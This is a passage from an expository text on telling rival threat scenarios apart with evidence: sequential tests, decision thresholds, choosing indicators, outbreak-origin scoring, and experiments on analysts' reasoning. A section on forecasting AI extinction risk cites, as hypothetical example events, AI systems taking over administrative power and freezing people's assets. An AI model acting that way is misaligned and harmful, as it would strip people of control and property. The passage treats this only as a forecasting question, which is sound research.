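For odds of 19 to 1 (a probability of 95%), ln R is 2.94. An indicator with a probability of 0.9 in A and 0.8 in B adds 0.118 to the log odds of A when it appears and subtracts 0.693 when it doesn't. If A is true, the average change per observation is 0.9 × 0.118 − 0.1 × 0.693, or about 0.037, so the observer needs roughly 2.94 / 0.037 = 80 observations. For an indicator with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.1, the average is 1.03 and the observer needs about 3.

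The table gives these results and those for the alarming event in the first section, which had a probability of 99% in one scenario and 95% in the other.

| Probability in A | Probability in B | Average evidence per observation if A is true | Observations needed if A is true | Observations needed if B is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.025 | 119 | 71 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.037 | 80 | 66 |
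| 0.7 | 0.1 | 1.03 | 3 | 4 |

The last two columns differ because the divergence depends on which scenario is true. In the first two rows, the event's absence is much stronger evidence than its presence, and absences are more common in B.

These numbers are averages, and individual cases vary widely. With the 0.9 and 0.8 indicator, the observer could reach 19 to 1 in favour of A after 25 observations, but only if the event occurred every time, because one absence cancels almost six occurrences. The probability of 25 occurrences in a row is about 7%.

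The approximation also has two small errors. It leaves out the cases in which the test stops early at the wrong answer. With a 5% chance of error, the average total at the end is 0.95 × 2.94 − 0.05 × 2.94, or 2.65, which reduces 80 observations to about 72. It also leaves out overshoot, the amount by which the last observation usually carries the total beyond the required level. Overshoot matters more for strong indicators. With the 0.7 and 0.1 indicator, one occurrence gives odds of only 7 to 1, but two in a row give 49 to 1. Counting all possible sequences gives an average of about 3.7 observations.

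Wald and Wolfowitz later proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average. Doerks, Ekström and Wang (2026), in *The relative efficiency of sequential tests*, calculated how much the test saves compared with a sample of fixed size. They studied an idealised case in which evidence arrives continuously and the observer allows the same error rate for both scenarios. The saving is 51% at an error rate of 5% and 58% at 1%. It is always between 36% and 75%, but it reaches 70% only when the error rate falls to about two in ten million.

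Their result is less favourable when the two allowed error rates differ, as they would for an observer who fears a missed attack far more than a false alarm. If both rates are very small and unequal, the saving in the slower scenario can almost disappear.

Wald's test also assumes that one of the two scenarios is true. If a third is true instead, and the event occurs in 85.5% of cases, between the 90% of A and the 80% of B, the total has no trend. Chance variation will still carry it to one of the two stopping levels, after a little over 100 observations on average. The observer will then have odds of 19 to 1 in favor of one false scenario over another. In *Some Improvements in Setting Limits for the Expected Number of Observations Required*, Wald found that his earlier limits on the length of the test were of little practical use when the average evidence was near zero, and derived better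 ones. These help to predict when the test will end, but its answer will still be wrong if neither scenario is true. An observer who suspects a third scenario has to add it to the comparison.

A more common mistake is to treat related observations as independent. Suppose three newspapers report an event with a probability of 0.7 in A and 0.1 in B. If each report rests on a separate event of this kind, the odds rise by a factor of 7 × 7 × 7 = 343. If all three papers copied the same agency, the odds rise by a factor of 7, because the second and third reports would have appeared in either scenario once the first had. In general, the likelihood ratio for a second observation has to take the first into account:

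P(E₂ | E₁, A) / P(E₂ | E₁, B)

Partial dependence can also make observations much less informative. If every pair among n observations has the same correlation ρ within a scenario, their average is only as precise as the average of n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ] independent observations. With a correlation of just 0.1, 80 observations are equivalent to about 9 independent ones. No number of them is equivalent to more than 10, so an observer who needs 80 independent observations can't make up the difference by collecting more of the same kind.

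This makes it harder to convert observations into time. If an indicator is available once a week, 80 observations take about a year and a half. Checking it every hour would produce 80 readings in less than four days, but most would probably repeat the previous one.

Dependence between events is sometimes evidence itself. In The Dalles, an observer who assessed each restaurant's outbreak separately would have missed that the outbreaks occurred together, which was some of the best evidence available.

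### When there are more than two scenarios

The delay depends mostly on the rival that most resembles the true scenario, so it does not usually grow in proportion to the number of scenarios. For the airport, Pozanco and colleagues define the worst-case distinctiveness (wcd) of a whole layout as the largest wcd of any pair of goals in it.

Adding a third gate at (3, 4), next to the right-hand gate, raises the wcd from 4 to 5. The new gate is five steps from the entrance and lies on a shortest route to the right-hand gate, which is one step further right. The staff therefore cannot tell which of the two gates a passenger wants until the passenger stops at the new gate or walks on. The barrier at the entrance does not help, because passengers for both gates turn right. If one harmful goal lies on the way to another, an observer may be unable to tell them apart until the first harm has happened.

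The same is true of uncertain evidence. Suppose the indicator has a probability of 0.7 in scenario A, 0.1 in scenario B and 0.6 in an added scenario C. If A is true, about 3 observations rule out B at odds of 19 to 1, but ruling out C takes about 136 because the divergence between A and C is only 0.022. Further scenarios that resemble B would add little to the total.

Engineers who monitor a process often have to notice that something has changed and also say which change it was. They call the combined task detection and isolation. Igor Nikiforov published a general theory of it in 1995. When the observer allows very few false alarms and wrong identifications, the worst average delay in his theory is approximately

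delay ≈ ln γ / D*

Here γ is the average time that the observer wants to pass before a false alarm or a wrong identification, and D* is the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence between any possible change and an alternative to it, including no change. With γ at 10,000 observations and D* at 0.022, the delay is about 420 observations. Making mistakes ten times rarer would add only about 105 observations, because the delay grows with the logarithm of γ, but halving D* would double the delay.

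An observer can therefore detect a threat quickly and still take a long time to identify it. In the first section's example, one alarming event was enough to detect a threat, but telling the two harmful scenarios apart would take about 119 such observations if A were true.

The observer can look for a different indicator that separates the closest pair, or stop trying to separate them. If A and C call for the same response, an observer who has ruled out B after three observations can act then, because the remaining 133 would not change the response.

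### When to stop waiting

Odds of 19 to 1 are a convention, and a decision may require much more or much less. Suppose a precaution costs C and fully averts a loss L. Acting costs C whatever happens. Doing nothing costs L with probability p, or pL on average. The precaution therefore pays when pL is greater than C, which means when

p > C / L

After the first wave of illness in The Dalles, officials could have posted guards at the salad bars. If the guards would have cost $50,000 and prevented a second attack costing $10 million (both figures are invented), they were worth hiring once the probability of that attack exceeded 0.5%. Officials who saw only a 1% chance of a second attack should still have hired them.

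This rule compares acting now with never acting, but a third option is to wait for one more observation. Suppose the precaution costs 10, the loss is 100 and the probability of an attack is 20%. The threshold is 10%, so acting now is better than doing nothing, with an expected cost of 10 instead of 20. Now suppose the observer can first check the indicator, which appears with probability 0.7 if an attack is coming and 0.1 if it isn't, and will act only if it appears.

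If an attack is coming, the observer acts in time in 70% of cases, losing 10, and loses 100 in the other 30%, for an average loss of 37. If no attack is coming, the observer acts needlessly in 10% of cases, losing 10 each time, for an average loss of 1. The overall average loss is 0.2 × 37 + 0.8 × 1 = 8.2, so waiting is better than acting now, which loses 10. This assumes that no attack arrives before the observation does. If more than one in seven attacks would, acting at once has the lower average loss.

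The calculation changes when a precaution suits only one scenario. In the first section's example, scenario A had a probability of 48.6% after the alarming event, and scenario B had 46.6%. Suppose both would cause the same loss, and a precaution costs 60% of that loss. If it works against only one scenario, it is not worth taking, because each scenario's probability is below 60%. If it works against both, it is worth taking, because their combined probability is about 95%. Broad precautions, such as closing the salad bars in The Dalles, are therefore worth more than narrow ones during a long identification delay.

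Some precautions do damage if the feared scenario is false. Let H be the average damage in that case. Acting now costs C + (1 − p)H on average, so it pays only when pL exceeds that amount, which gives

p > (C + H) / (L + H)

A precaution can cause such damage by making an adversary feel threatened. Suppose a precaution costs 1 and averts a loss of 100, so the simple threshold is 1%. Suppose also that, if the adversary had no plans to attack, the precaution has a 5% risk of provoking a conflict that would also cost 100. Then H is 5 and the threshold rises to 5.7%. With a 50% risk of provocation, it rises to 34%. The precaution may also lead an adversary who did plan to attack to do so earlier. If it then averts only half of the loss, the threshold with the 5% risk rises from 5.7% to about 11%.

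Provocation can also make later evidence less informative. If the other side arms itself after the defender has acted, it may be carrying out an old plan or responding to a new threat. Both explanations predict the same behaviour, so an indicator that would have separated them before the defender acted may now have a likelihood ratio close to 1. A defender who expects to provoke the other side has a reason to collect that evidence before acting, if there is time, or to choose a precaution that the other side will not notice.

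## Choosing indicators that separate the scenarios

Defenders who have time to collect more evidence can better choose what to look for if they first work out how likely each possible observation is in every scenario they are considering. The most alarming events are often poor indicators because several scenarios would produce them.

### From scenarios to indicators

Suppose a country is massing troops near a neighbour's border. The neighbour's analysts start by listing rival scenarios: the troops may be there for an exercise, to apply pressure in a dispute, or to invade. The analysts add "none of these", because the true explanation may be one nobody has thought of, such as a coup at home.

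Analysts can give "none of these" a rough probability, say 5%, even though it implies no definite predictions. Suppose they then observe an event with a probability of only 1% in each named scenario, and guess that it would be 20 times as likely if something else were going on. The probability of "none of these" rises to about 51%. The factor of 20 is a guess, but an event that is surprising in every named scenario is a good reason to look for another scenario.

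Next, the analysts list the events they would expect in each scenario, in order, and compare the lists. All three might begin with trains full of tanks, new camps and heavy radio traffic. They differ once an army that expects to fight prepares for casualties. Donated red blood cells keep for only about six weeks in a refrigerator, so a commander has little reason to send large stocks to an exercise. The arrival of blood at field hospitals is therefore likely to separate the scenarios.

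The analysts then estimate how probable each candidate indicator is in each scenario. For example, they might give massed troops a probability of 95% in an exercise, 95% in a pressure campaign and 99% in an invasion, and field hospitals stocked with blood 5%, 15% and 80% (all figures are invented). Because massed troops are almost equally likely in all three scenarios, the analysts drop them from the list of discriminating indicators, although they helped reveal that something was happening.

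Finally, the analysts write down what each result would mean. If the three named scenarios are equally likely at first (leaving out "none of these" for simplicity), seeing the blood stocks changes their probabilities to 5%, 15% and 80%, while looking and finding none changes them to 47.5%, 42.5% and 10%. Recording these interpretations in advance makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome result. The analysts can also agree with decision-makers on a response to each result.

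The figures for the less dangerous scenarios matter as much as the figure for invasion. Suppose this army usually brings blood stocks on exercises to train its medics, so the figure for an exercise is 60%, not 5%. Seeing the stocks would then raise the probability of invasion only to 52%.

### Rating evidence in words

Analysts often rate evidence in words or symbols instead of probabilities. Heuer developed the best-known method for doing this, the analysis of competing hypotheses, and describes it in a chapter of that name in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*. He wanted to break the habit of choosing a favourite explanation, finding that the evidence fits it and looking no further.

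In the first of the method's eight steps, analysts brainstorm hypotheses in a group, because people working alone tend to miss possibilities. Heuer warns that more than seven hypotheses may be unmanageable. He also cautions against rejecting a hypothesis just because no evidence supports it yet. His main example is deception, since a well-planned deception leaves little evidence.

The analysts then list the evidence, including their own assumptions, and draw a matrix with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. They go row by row, marking whether each item is consistent with each hypothesis. Heuer illustrates this with invented evidence about whether Iraq would retaliate after the United States bombed its intelligence headquarters in 1993. A public statement by Saddam Hussein gets the same mark under every hypothesis, because he might say the same thing whatever he planned.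 An increase in radio broadcasts to Iraqi agents is more likely if he plans to retaliate, so it helps to separate the hypotheses.

In the fourth step, the analysts move evidence without diagnostic value to a separate list. They may also reword the hypotheses, or merge two that hardly any evidence separates. They then read down each hypothesis's column, looking mainly at the minuses, which mark conflicting evidence. The hypothesis with the fewest minuses is provisionally the most likely. Heuer gives much less weight to the pluses, because an analyst can list a lot of evidence consistent with almost any reasonable hypothesis.

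The remaining steps guard against overconfidence. Analysts check how much their conclusion depends on a few pieces of evidence that might be wrong or planted. They report the likelihood of every hypothesis and name future events that would change their minds.

Counting minuses can give the wrong answer. Suppose two items of evidence are each half as likely under hypothesis A as under B, and a third is 50 times less likely under B than under A. A gets two minuses and B gets one, but if the items are independent, together they favour A by 12.5 to 1. Heuer accepts that the count gives only a rough ranking, and suggests that analysts can replace the marks with the probability of each item under each hypothesis, which are the figures Bayes' rule requires. Researchers have run experiments to test whether analysts who follow the method reach better judgements.

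Randolph Pherson, who wrote a later book with Heuer, applied a similar matrix to events that have not happened yet. The training presentation by Pherson Associates names five qualities of a good indicator. Analysts must be able to observe it or collect information about it. It should be valid, so that it points to what they want to know, and reliable, so that different people would read it the same way. It should also be stable over time and unique to one scenario. Vague words make an indicator less reliable, since two guards may disagree about whether a visitor looks "nervous".

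Analysts can check indicators with Pherson's Indicators Validator. They write mutually exclusive scenarios across the top of a matrix and candidate indicators down the side. They rate each indicator in each scenario as "highly likely", "likely", "could appear", "unlikely" or "highly unlikely". They then sort the list so the most diagnostic indicators are at the top, and eliminate those with few "unlikely" or "highly unlikely" ratings. Massed troops would be highly likely in all three border scenarios, so the analysts would eliminate that indicator. They would keep the blood stocks indicator, which is likely in an invasion and unlikely or highly unlikely otherwise.

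The elimination rule works well for events whose appearance is informative, but it can remove events whose absence is informative. Suppose an army about to invade almost always cancels its officers' leave (95%), and an army on exercise or applying pressure does so half the time. The ratings are "highly likely", "could" and "could", so the rule would remove the indicator because none of them is "unlikely". Yet if the officers go on leave as usual, the probability of invasion falls from 33% to 5%. The technique partly protects against this mistake, because Pherson Associates also tell analysts to ask whether an indicator is necessary to a scenario, and an analyst who takes that question seriously would keep this one.

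### Measuring an indicator in bits

Ratings in words make it hard to compare an indicator that appears often and shifts the odds a little with one that appears rarely and shifts them a lot. Expected information gain combines frequency and size of shift in one number, which is how much an observer can expect uncertainty to fall after checking the indicator.

Information theory measures uncertainty by a quantity called entropy. For scenarios with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is

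H = −(p₁ × log₂ p₁ + p₂ × log₂ p₂ + …)

The unit is the bit. A fair coin toss has an uncertainty of 1 bit, and three equally likely scenarios have 1.58 bits. If E is the appearance of an indicator, then

expected gain = H(before) − [P(E) × H(after E) + P(not E) × H(after no E)]

With equal prior probabilities, the chance of seeing the blood stocks is the average of 5%, 15% and 80%, or one in three. If the analysts see them, the remaining uncertainty is 0.88 bits. If they don't, it is 1.37 bits. The average weighted by the probability of each result is 1.21 bits, so the expected gain is 0.38 bits. For massed troops, the expected gain is about 0.01 bits.

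The table adds three more invented indicators. The last two columns give the probability of invasion after the analysts have checked, starting from 33%.

| Indicator | Exercise | Pressure | Invasion | Expected gain (bits) | Invasion if seen | Invasion if not seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Massed troops | 95% | 95% | 99% | 0.01 | 34% | 9% |
| Field hospitals stocked with blood | 5% | 15% | 80% | 0.38 | 80% | 10% |
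| Officers' leave cancelled | 50% | 50% | 95% | 0.17 | 49% | 5% |
| Reservists called up for a year | 20% | 30% | 70% | 0.14 | 58% | 17% |
| Public date for the troops to go home | 90% | 10% | 50% | 0.35 | 33% | 33% |

Massed troops score badly as an indicator. Their absence would be reassuring, but the analysts would see them more than 96% of the time, so they can expect to learn little by looking.

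The public date scores almost as high as the blood stocks, but it doesn't help the defender judge whether an invasion is coming. It separates an exercise from a pressure campaign, which may be useful to a diplomat but not to a general. Analysts can avoid this problem by measuring information gain for the question that matters to the decision. For the question of whether an invasion is coming, the public date provides no gain and the blood stocks provide 0.36 bits.

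The scores are also valid only for what analysts currently know. An army that stocks blood has probably cancelled leave too, so after seeing one sign, analysts should recalculate the value of checking for the other. If they chose the indicators with the highest original scores, they might collect several versions of the same evidence.

### Scoring natural and deliberate outbreaks

Epidemiologists have built scoring systems to tell natural outbreaks from deliberate ones. Grunow and Finke published the most widely used one in *A procedure for differentiating between the intentional release of biological warfare agents* (2002). They developed it after a tularaemia epidemic in Kosovo between October 1999 and May 2000. Rodents can carry the bacterium that causes tularaemia, but it is also a potential biological weapon. Kosovo had just been through a war, and local representatives and relief organisations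 wanted to know whether someone had released the bacteria on purpose.

Chen, Chughtai and MacIntyre (2017), in *A Systematic Review of Risk Analysis Tools*, describe how the scoring works. Two of the 13 criteria are conclusive, namely identification of the microbe as a biological warfare agent and proof that someone released it as a weapon. When investigators lack such proof, they rely on the other 11:

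- the risk of a biological attack, and any threat of one;
- special features of the microbe, and a high concentration of it in the environment;
- unusual geography, timing, intensity or means of transmission;
- unusually rapid spread, or spread limited to one population;
- unusual symptoms.

Investigators give each of the 11 criteria 0 to 3 points, multiply the points by a weight of 1, 2 or 3, and add the results. The maximum total is 54. A deliberate release is rated "unlikely" at up to 17 points, "doubtful" from 18 to 35, "likely" from 36 to 50 and "highly likely" from 51 to 54.

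Grunow and Finke judged a deliberate release in Kosovo "doubtful". Germany's *A Procedure for Differentiating Between the Intentional Release of Biological Warfare Agents* (2004), a summary for members of the Biological Weapons Convention, changed the word to "unlikely", a lower band on the same scale. The field investigation supported a natural origin. *Tularemia Outbreak Investigation in Kosovo* reports 327 confirmed cases in 21 of the 29 municipalities. Investigators compared 46 affected households with 76 unaffected ones and concluded that people had probably caught the disease from food or water contaminated by rodents. War damage to housing and sanitation helped the infection spread.

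Adding points has some justification in probability theory because the logarithms of independent likelihood ratios can be added. A weighted total could therefore work if each point stood for a fixed amount of evidence. But the criteria overlap, so an explosive outbreak may earn points for both intensity and rapid spread, and investigators would then count much the same fact twice.

Chen and colleagues report that the tool classified eight of 13 past outbreaks correctly. It identified only three of the eight outbreaks they count as real attacks, so it got all five natural outbreaks right. Based on this very small sample, the probability of a low score is 5/8 in an attack and close to 1 in a natural outbreak, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 0.6. If investigators thought an attack was 10% likely, a low score should reduce that only to about 6.5%.

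Correct verdicts on natural outbreaks are also of limited use. Chen and colleagues point out that health authorities already assume outbreaks are natural, so a tool that confirms this rarely changes what they do. *Converging and emerging threats to health security* adds that public health agencies do not routinely use such tools. *Natural outbreaks and bioterrorism* notes that researchers set the criteria and weights using past outbreaks and have not shown that these work on new ones.

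A choice between natural and deliberate also leaves out accidents. The 13 test cases include the 1979 anthrax outbreak in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, which followed an accidental leak from a military laboratory. Radosavljevic and colleagues later developed a system with 33 criteria and four scenarios: a natural outbreak of a familiar disease, a natural outbreak of a new or returning disease, an accidental release, and a deliberate release.

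*Analysis of COVID-19 outbreak origin in China in 2019* applies this longer system and gives 17 points to an accidental release and 12 to a natural outbreak of a new pathogen. Six criteria concern a perpetrator and do not apply to a natural outbreak, and 23 of the other 27 have the same mark for both scenarios, so most of the marks do not help separate them. The five-point lead comes from four criteria about the affected population and one about sophistication. The system does not estimate how much more likely any of these features is after an accident, so the result is weak evidence about the pandemic's origin.

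Better criteria for identifying laboratory accidents need evidence from both accidental and natural outbreaks. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* identifies 33 indicators, including unusual strains and earlier safety incidents, in seven confirmed laboratory-associated outbreaks. Such cases help researchers estimate how often a feature appears after an accident, but to calculate a likelihood ratio, they also need to know how often it appears in natural outbreaks.

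### Asking experts for early questions

Analysts have few past cases to learn from when the feared event has never happened. The Forecasting Research Institute developed a method for finding useful early questions in this situation. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues tested it in *Conditional Trees* (2024) on whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They defined extinction as a fall in the human population below 5,000, with AI as a proximate cause.

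A conditional tree is a diagram of events that would change the probability of a final outcome. In an example with invented numbers, learning that a person has been vaccinated halves the probability that they will catch a disease. Learning next that they have been exposed multiplies it by 3.5.

The researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Each gave a probability for the final outcome, then named earlier events that would substantially change that probability. An event had to have at least a 10% chance of happening, in some cases given that an earlier event in the tree had happened. Each interviewee chose two to five of these events and estimated how much each would change their forecast.

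The researchers then turned the suggestions into 75 questions with precise conditions, which make it much harder to argue later about whether an event happened. For example, one expert worried that AI systems might take over administrative power. The resulting question lists several events that would count if they happened by 2030, such as AI systems freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for over a year.

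Eight superforecasters ranked the questions. They estimated how likely each event was, and what they would believe about extinction if it did or didn't happen. The researchers used these answers to calculate each question's "value of information", meaning how much a forecaster expects to change their mind on learning the answer. They also expressed this value as a percentage of the maximum possible for any question.

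Dramatic events that almost never happen score low in this calculation. In the border example, a captured order to attack might raise the probability of invasion to 99%. But if the analysts have only a 1% chance of obtaining such an order, the expected gain is about 0.015 bits, far less than for the blood stocks.

McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of their questions with 10 popular AI questions from forecasting websites. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten popular ones. Among questions with answers due by 2030, theirs were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. The best, about AI causing large-scale deaths and an ineffectual response, reached only 6.3% of the maximum score. By contrast, the blood stocks would remove about 40% of the uncertainty about an invasion, measured in bits. Good early questions about a distant and disputed outcome may be much less informative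 than that.

The comparison was not very demanding, since forecasting websites don't choose their questions to be informative about extinction. The sample was also small, and the forecasters made some of their estimates in a minute or less. A larger problem is that the scores measure how much people expect to change their minds. If a forecaster misunderstands what an event would imply, the question can score highly and still be poor evidence. The first answers are due in 2030, and the researchers hope to check from then on whether forecasters change their views as they predicted.

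### When an expected event does not happen

If seeing an event would make a scenario more likely, failing to see it must make the scenario less likely. This follows from the rules of probability:

P(A) = P(E) × P(A | E) + P(not E) × P(A | not E)

The probability before looking is a weighted average of the two probabilities the observer might have afterwards, so if one result would raise it, the other must lower it. For the blood stocks, one third of 80% plus two thirds of 10% gives the original 33%.

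People often overlook the absence of expected evidence because they concentrate on the reports they have. Heuer advises analysts to ask what they should be seeing if a hypothesis were true. When an adversary may be about to attack, the preparations it has not made can be more informative than those it has.

Not seeing an event is weaker evidence that it didn't happen when analysts are more likely to miss it. Suppose they have only a 50% chance of detecting blood stocks that are there. If they find none, the probability of invasion falls from 33% to 24%, whereas it would fall to 10% if they were certain to detect any stocks. Finding the stocks raises the probability to 80% in either case, provided that the analysts never mistake something else for them.

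India's nuclear tests of May 1998 surprised American intelligence, which had reported no indication that India would test soon. Heuer argues that analysts should have considered that India might be preparing a test and hiding the preparations. If India was hiding them well, analysts would probably see no preparations, just as they would if no test was coming. He recommends that before writing "there is no evidence that," analysts ask whether they could realistically expect to see evidence if the hypothesis were true.

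The date of the observation also matters. If an army moves its blood supplies only in the last week before an attack, seeing no such movement a month earlier has a likelihood ratio close to 1. The absence becomes informative only as the time for the expected event passes. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, which compares people concerned about that risk with sceptics, includes a question about whether AI systems will show a particular set of dangerous capabilities by a deadline. The concerned group would become less worried if the deadline passed without them, because years of progress would not have produced something the group had thought plausible.

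### Tests that provoke a response

Observers don't always have to wait for an informative event. They can sometimes do something that would provoke different responses in different scenarios.

American codebreakers used such a test in May 1942. They knew Japan planned to attack a place code-named AF and believed it was Midway, an American base in the Pacific, but some officials doubted this. The codebreakers arranged for Midway to announce by uncoded radio that its water plant had broken down. Soon afterwards, they read a Japanese message reporting that AF was short of water. Such a message was very likely if AF was Midway and extremely unlikely otherwise.

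In the border example, the defender could ask to send observers to the supposed exercise. Suppose the other government would agree with 80% probability if it was really holding an exercise, 40% if it was applying pressure, and 10% if it was planning to invade. The expected gain is 0.27 bits, which is less than for the blood stocks, but the defender can make the request at once. A refusal would raise the probability of invasion from 33% to 53%, and an acceptance would lower it to 8%.

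In *Sequential Design of Experiments*, the statistician Herman Chernoff (1959) gives a method for choosing between repeatable tests. At each stage, the observer identifies the scenario that looks most likely, then chooses the test, or mixture of tests, that gives the most evidence on average against whichever rival is hardest to rule out. As tests come to require very few resources, or the observer demands near certainty, no other method does substantially better.

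A mixture of tests may work much better than any single test. Suppose invasion now looks most likely, and the defender can also offer a small concession in the dispute. The probability that the other side would withdraw some troops in return is 20% in an exercise, 60% in a pressure campaign and 10% in an invasion. If an invasion is coming, the approximation in the previous section gives the number of tests needed to reach odds of 19 to 1 in favor of invasion over both other scenarios.

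| Tests used | Hardest rival to rule out | Approximate number of tests |
|---|---|---|
| Requests to send observers | Pressure | 13 |
| Offers of a concession | Exercise | 80 |
| One request for every two offers | Exercise | 7 |

The request and the offer work better together because the request separates invasion well from an exercise but poorly from pressure, while the offer separates it well from pressure but poorly from an exercise. A government would soon notice a long series of requests and offers, and its answers would not be independent of one another, so the numbers describe an ideal case. The advice to choose a test for the rival scenario that is still hardest to exclude applies even when only one test is used.

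A test that an adversary recognises may be worthless or misleading. An invader who knows that a refusal looks suspicious may accept observers and show them a harmless unit. The Midway test worked because the Japanese had no reason to suspect that the report of a broken water plant was a trick. Like a precaution, a test may also provoke the other side.

### Early indicators and late ones

The evidence that best separates the scenarios often arrives late. Troops crossing the border would confirm an invasion, but by then the defender would have lost the chance to prepare. Analysts therefore have to weigh an indicator's diagnostic value against the time it leaves to respond.

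The call-up of reservists has an expected gain of 0.14 bits, and the blood stocks have one of 0.38 bits. Suppose the call-up becomes visible two months before an invasion and the blood stocks a week before. An invasion would cause a loss of 100, and a precaution costs 40. The precaution would avert the whole loss if taken two months ahead, but only 60% of it if taken a week ahead.

If the defender never acts, the average loss is 33.3. Acting immediately results in a loss of 40. A defender who acts only on seeing the call-up has an average loss of 26.0, and one who acts only on seeing the blood stocks has an average loss of 30.7. The call-up is the better choice here, although it is the weaker indicator, because it comes in time. The blood stocks would be the better choice if a precaution in the last week could avert more than about 78% of the loss.

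Defenders can change this comparison by preparing to respond faster. Suppose they store equipment near the border, so that a precaution taken in the last week averts 90% of the loss. Waiting for the blood stocks would then reduce the average loss to 22.7, so the storage would be worth up to 3.3 compared with relying on the call-up alone.

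## How well people use discriminating evidence

Good indicators are useful only if people look for them and draw the right conclusions from what they find. Psychologists have tested both skills, at first mostly in students and later in intelligence analysts. Participants have generally done poorly, although some of the early results were not as bad as they seemed.

### Asking about one explanation only

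In 1979, psychologists Michael Doherty, Clifford Mynatt, Ryan Tweney and Michael Schiavo gave people two facts and two hypotheses that might explain them. Participants could look at two of four hidden figures, which showed how probable each fact was under each hypothesis. They needed both figures for the same fact to calculate a likelihood ratio, but the overwhelming majority chose a different pair and drew a conclusion anyway. The researchers named this pseudodiagnosticity.

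Doherty, Schiavo and colleagues (1981), in *The influence of feedback and diagnostic data on pseudodiagnosticity*, repeated the experiment with 167 psychology students. The students imagined finding a pot on the seabed, with a wide mouth and a curved handle, that came from either Coral Island or Shell Island. They could remove two stickers to see how common a feature was on an island. These were the figures for the first pot:

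| Feature | Coral Island | Shell Island |
|---|---|---|
| Wide mouth | 61% | 66% |
| Curved handle | 52% | 58% |

Both features are slightly more common on Shell Island, but a student who looks only at the Coral Island figures learns that both are common there and may decide that the pot is from Coral Island. Only 23% of the students compared the same feature on both islands, fewer than the third who would have done so by choosing two of the four figures at random.

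The students then worked on three more pots and learned after each one whether they had named the right island. This feedback taught them little, because a poor method often gives the right answer. Of the 66 students in the control group whose previous answer had been right, 65 kept the same method in the last round, whether or not it was sound. A second group also had to remove a third sticker each time, which always completed a comparison. By the fourth pot, 71% of that group chose a proper comparison themselves, compared with 33% of the control group. Even so, only 28 of the 167 students could explain why they needed figures from both islands.

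The design made the students look somewhat worse than they were. They had to name an island for every pot, so answering did not necessarily show overconfidence. The evidence was also weak. If the two features are independent, the four figures together give Shell Island a probability of only 55%, but the feedback treated it as the correct answer.

### When the "useless" figure is useful

Many later experiments gave participants one figure and let them ask for one more. Suppose participants are told that the first fact has a probability of 65% under hypothesis A. They can ask how probable it is under hypothesis B or ask about the second fact. Doherty's group held that only the first request could help.

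Crupi, Tentori and Lombardi (2009), in *Pseudodiagnosticity Revisited*, showed that this is wrong, because a person who does not know a figure can still have an expectation about it. They assume that A and B are equally likely at first and that the facts are independent within each hypothesis. They also assume that a hidden figure could be anything from 0 to 100%, with every value equally likely, so that its average is 50%. The two known facts then have a probability of 0.65 × 0.5 under A and 0.5 × 0.5 under B. If a is the figure the participant already has, the probability of A is

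P(A) = a / (a + ½) = 0.65 / 1.15 ≈ 57%

A participant who had to decide now would choose A and have a 57% chance of being right. Asking how probable the first fact is under B would raise that chance to about 62%. Asking for the supposedly worthless figure, the probability of the second fact under A, would raise it to about 65%.

The reason is that learning the second fact is unlikely under A could be very informative. If its probability under A turned out to be only 10%, the probability of B would rise to 79%. If the probability of the first fact under B turned out to be 90%, the probability of B would rise only to 58%.

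When the known figure is below 50%, asking about B is the better choice. Crupi and colleagues compared this with experiments that Mynatt and others published in 1993, in which a majority made the better choice in both cases tested. 59% of participants asked for the second figure about A when the known figure was 65%, and 57% asked about B when it was 35%.

Crupi and colleagues do not conclude that people are good at choosing evidence. Participants may simply ask about whichever hypothesis looks more likely at the moment, a habit that happens to work in this task.

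It would work less well in many real investigations, where the hidden figures are related. For example, fever and cough are common in both anthrax and influenza. A doctor who knows this and learns that another symptom is common in anthrax should suspect that it is common in influenza too, and will learn little without comparing the two diseases. Crupi and colleagues accept that their analysis does not cover tasks in which people use such background knowledge. Their reply defends the students well, but it gives investigators little reason to stop asking about the rival explanation.

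Other experiments they review suggest that people's performance depends heavily on how the task presents the evidence. In one from 1983, participants had to work out whether a club member at a party was a professor or a business executive. Between 34.5% and 78%, depending on the version of the task, recognised that the share of executives who belonged to the club was relevant. In another, from 1986, participants saw how common each trait was in two species of imaginary creature before choosing what to ask. They tended to ask about the traits whose frequencies differed most between the species, which was the best strategy.

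*Relevance-driven information search in "pseudodiagnostic" reasoning* (2012) cites earlier research suggesting that people look for diagnostic evidence more readily when they are choosing between two actions than when they are inferring which hypothesis is true.

### Trials with analysts

Richards Heuer's method, analysis of competing hypotheses, should help with this problem because analysts rate every piece of evidence under every hypothesis. Lehner, Adelman and colleagues (2008), in *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, tested the method on professionals, half of whom had experience of intelligence analysis. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, put the number of participants at 24. The participants received evidence in stages, and the later evidence supported a hypothesis that the earlier evidence had contradicted.

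Lehner's team measured confirmation bias by how strongly people's confidence in their first hypothesis predicted that they would read later evidence as supporting it. The method reduced this bias in participants without analytic experience, but not in the experienced analysts, who had shown less bias to begin with. It did not seem to make people more willing to change their minds. All these results are uncertain because the study had 24 people, about six in each of four conditions.

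A larger trial involved 50 British intelligence analysts with an average of 14 months' experience. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) reports how accurate the analysts were, and Dhami and colleagues report how the same analysts reached their conclusions. Half of the analysts, chosen at random, took a half-day course in the method and then had to use it. The other half worked however they liked and took the course afterwards.

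The analysts had to judge which of four tribes a captured man belonged to. The Acanda made up 5% of the region's population, the Bango 20%, the Conda 30% and the Dengo 45%. They knew 12 facts about him, such as his age group and languages, and how common each fact was in every tribe. If the facts are independent within each tribe, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 46% for Conda, 31% for Dengo, 15% for Bango and 8% for Acanda.

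| Measure | Trained group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in the four probabilities | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Total of the four probabilities (should be 100%) | 177% | 154% |
| Correlation between rated and actual usefulness of the facts | 0.68 | 0.17 |
| Chose the most likely tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
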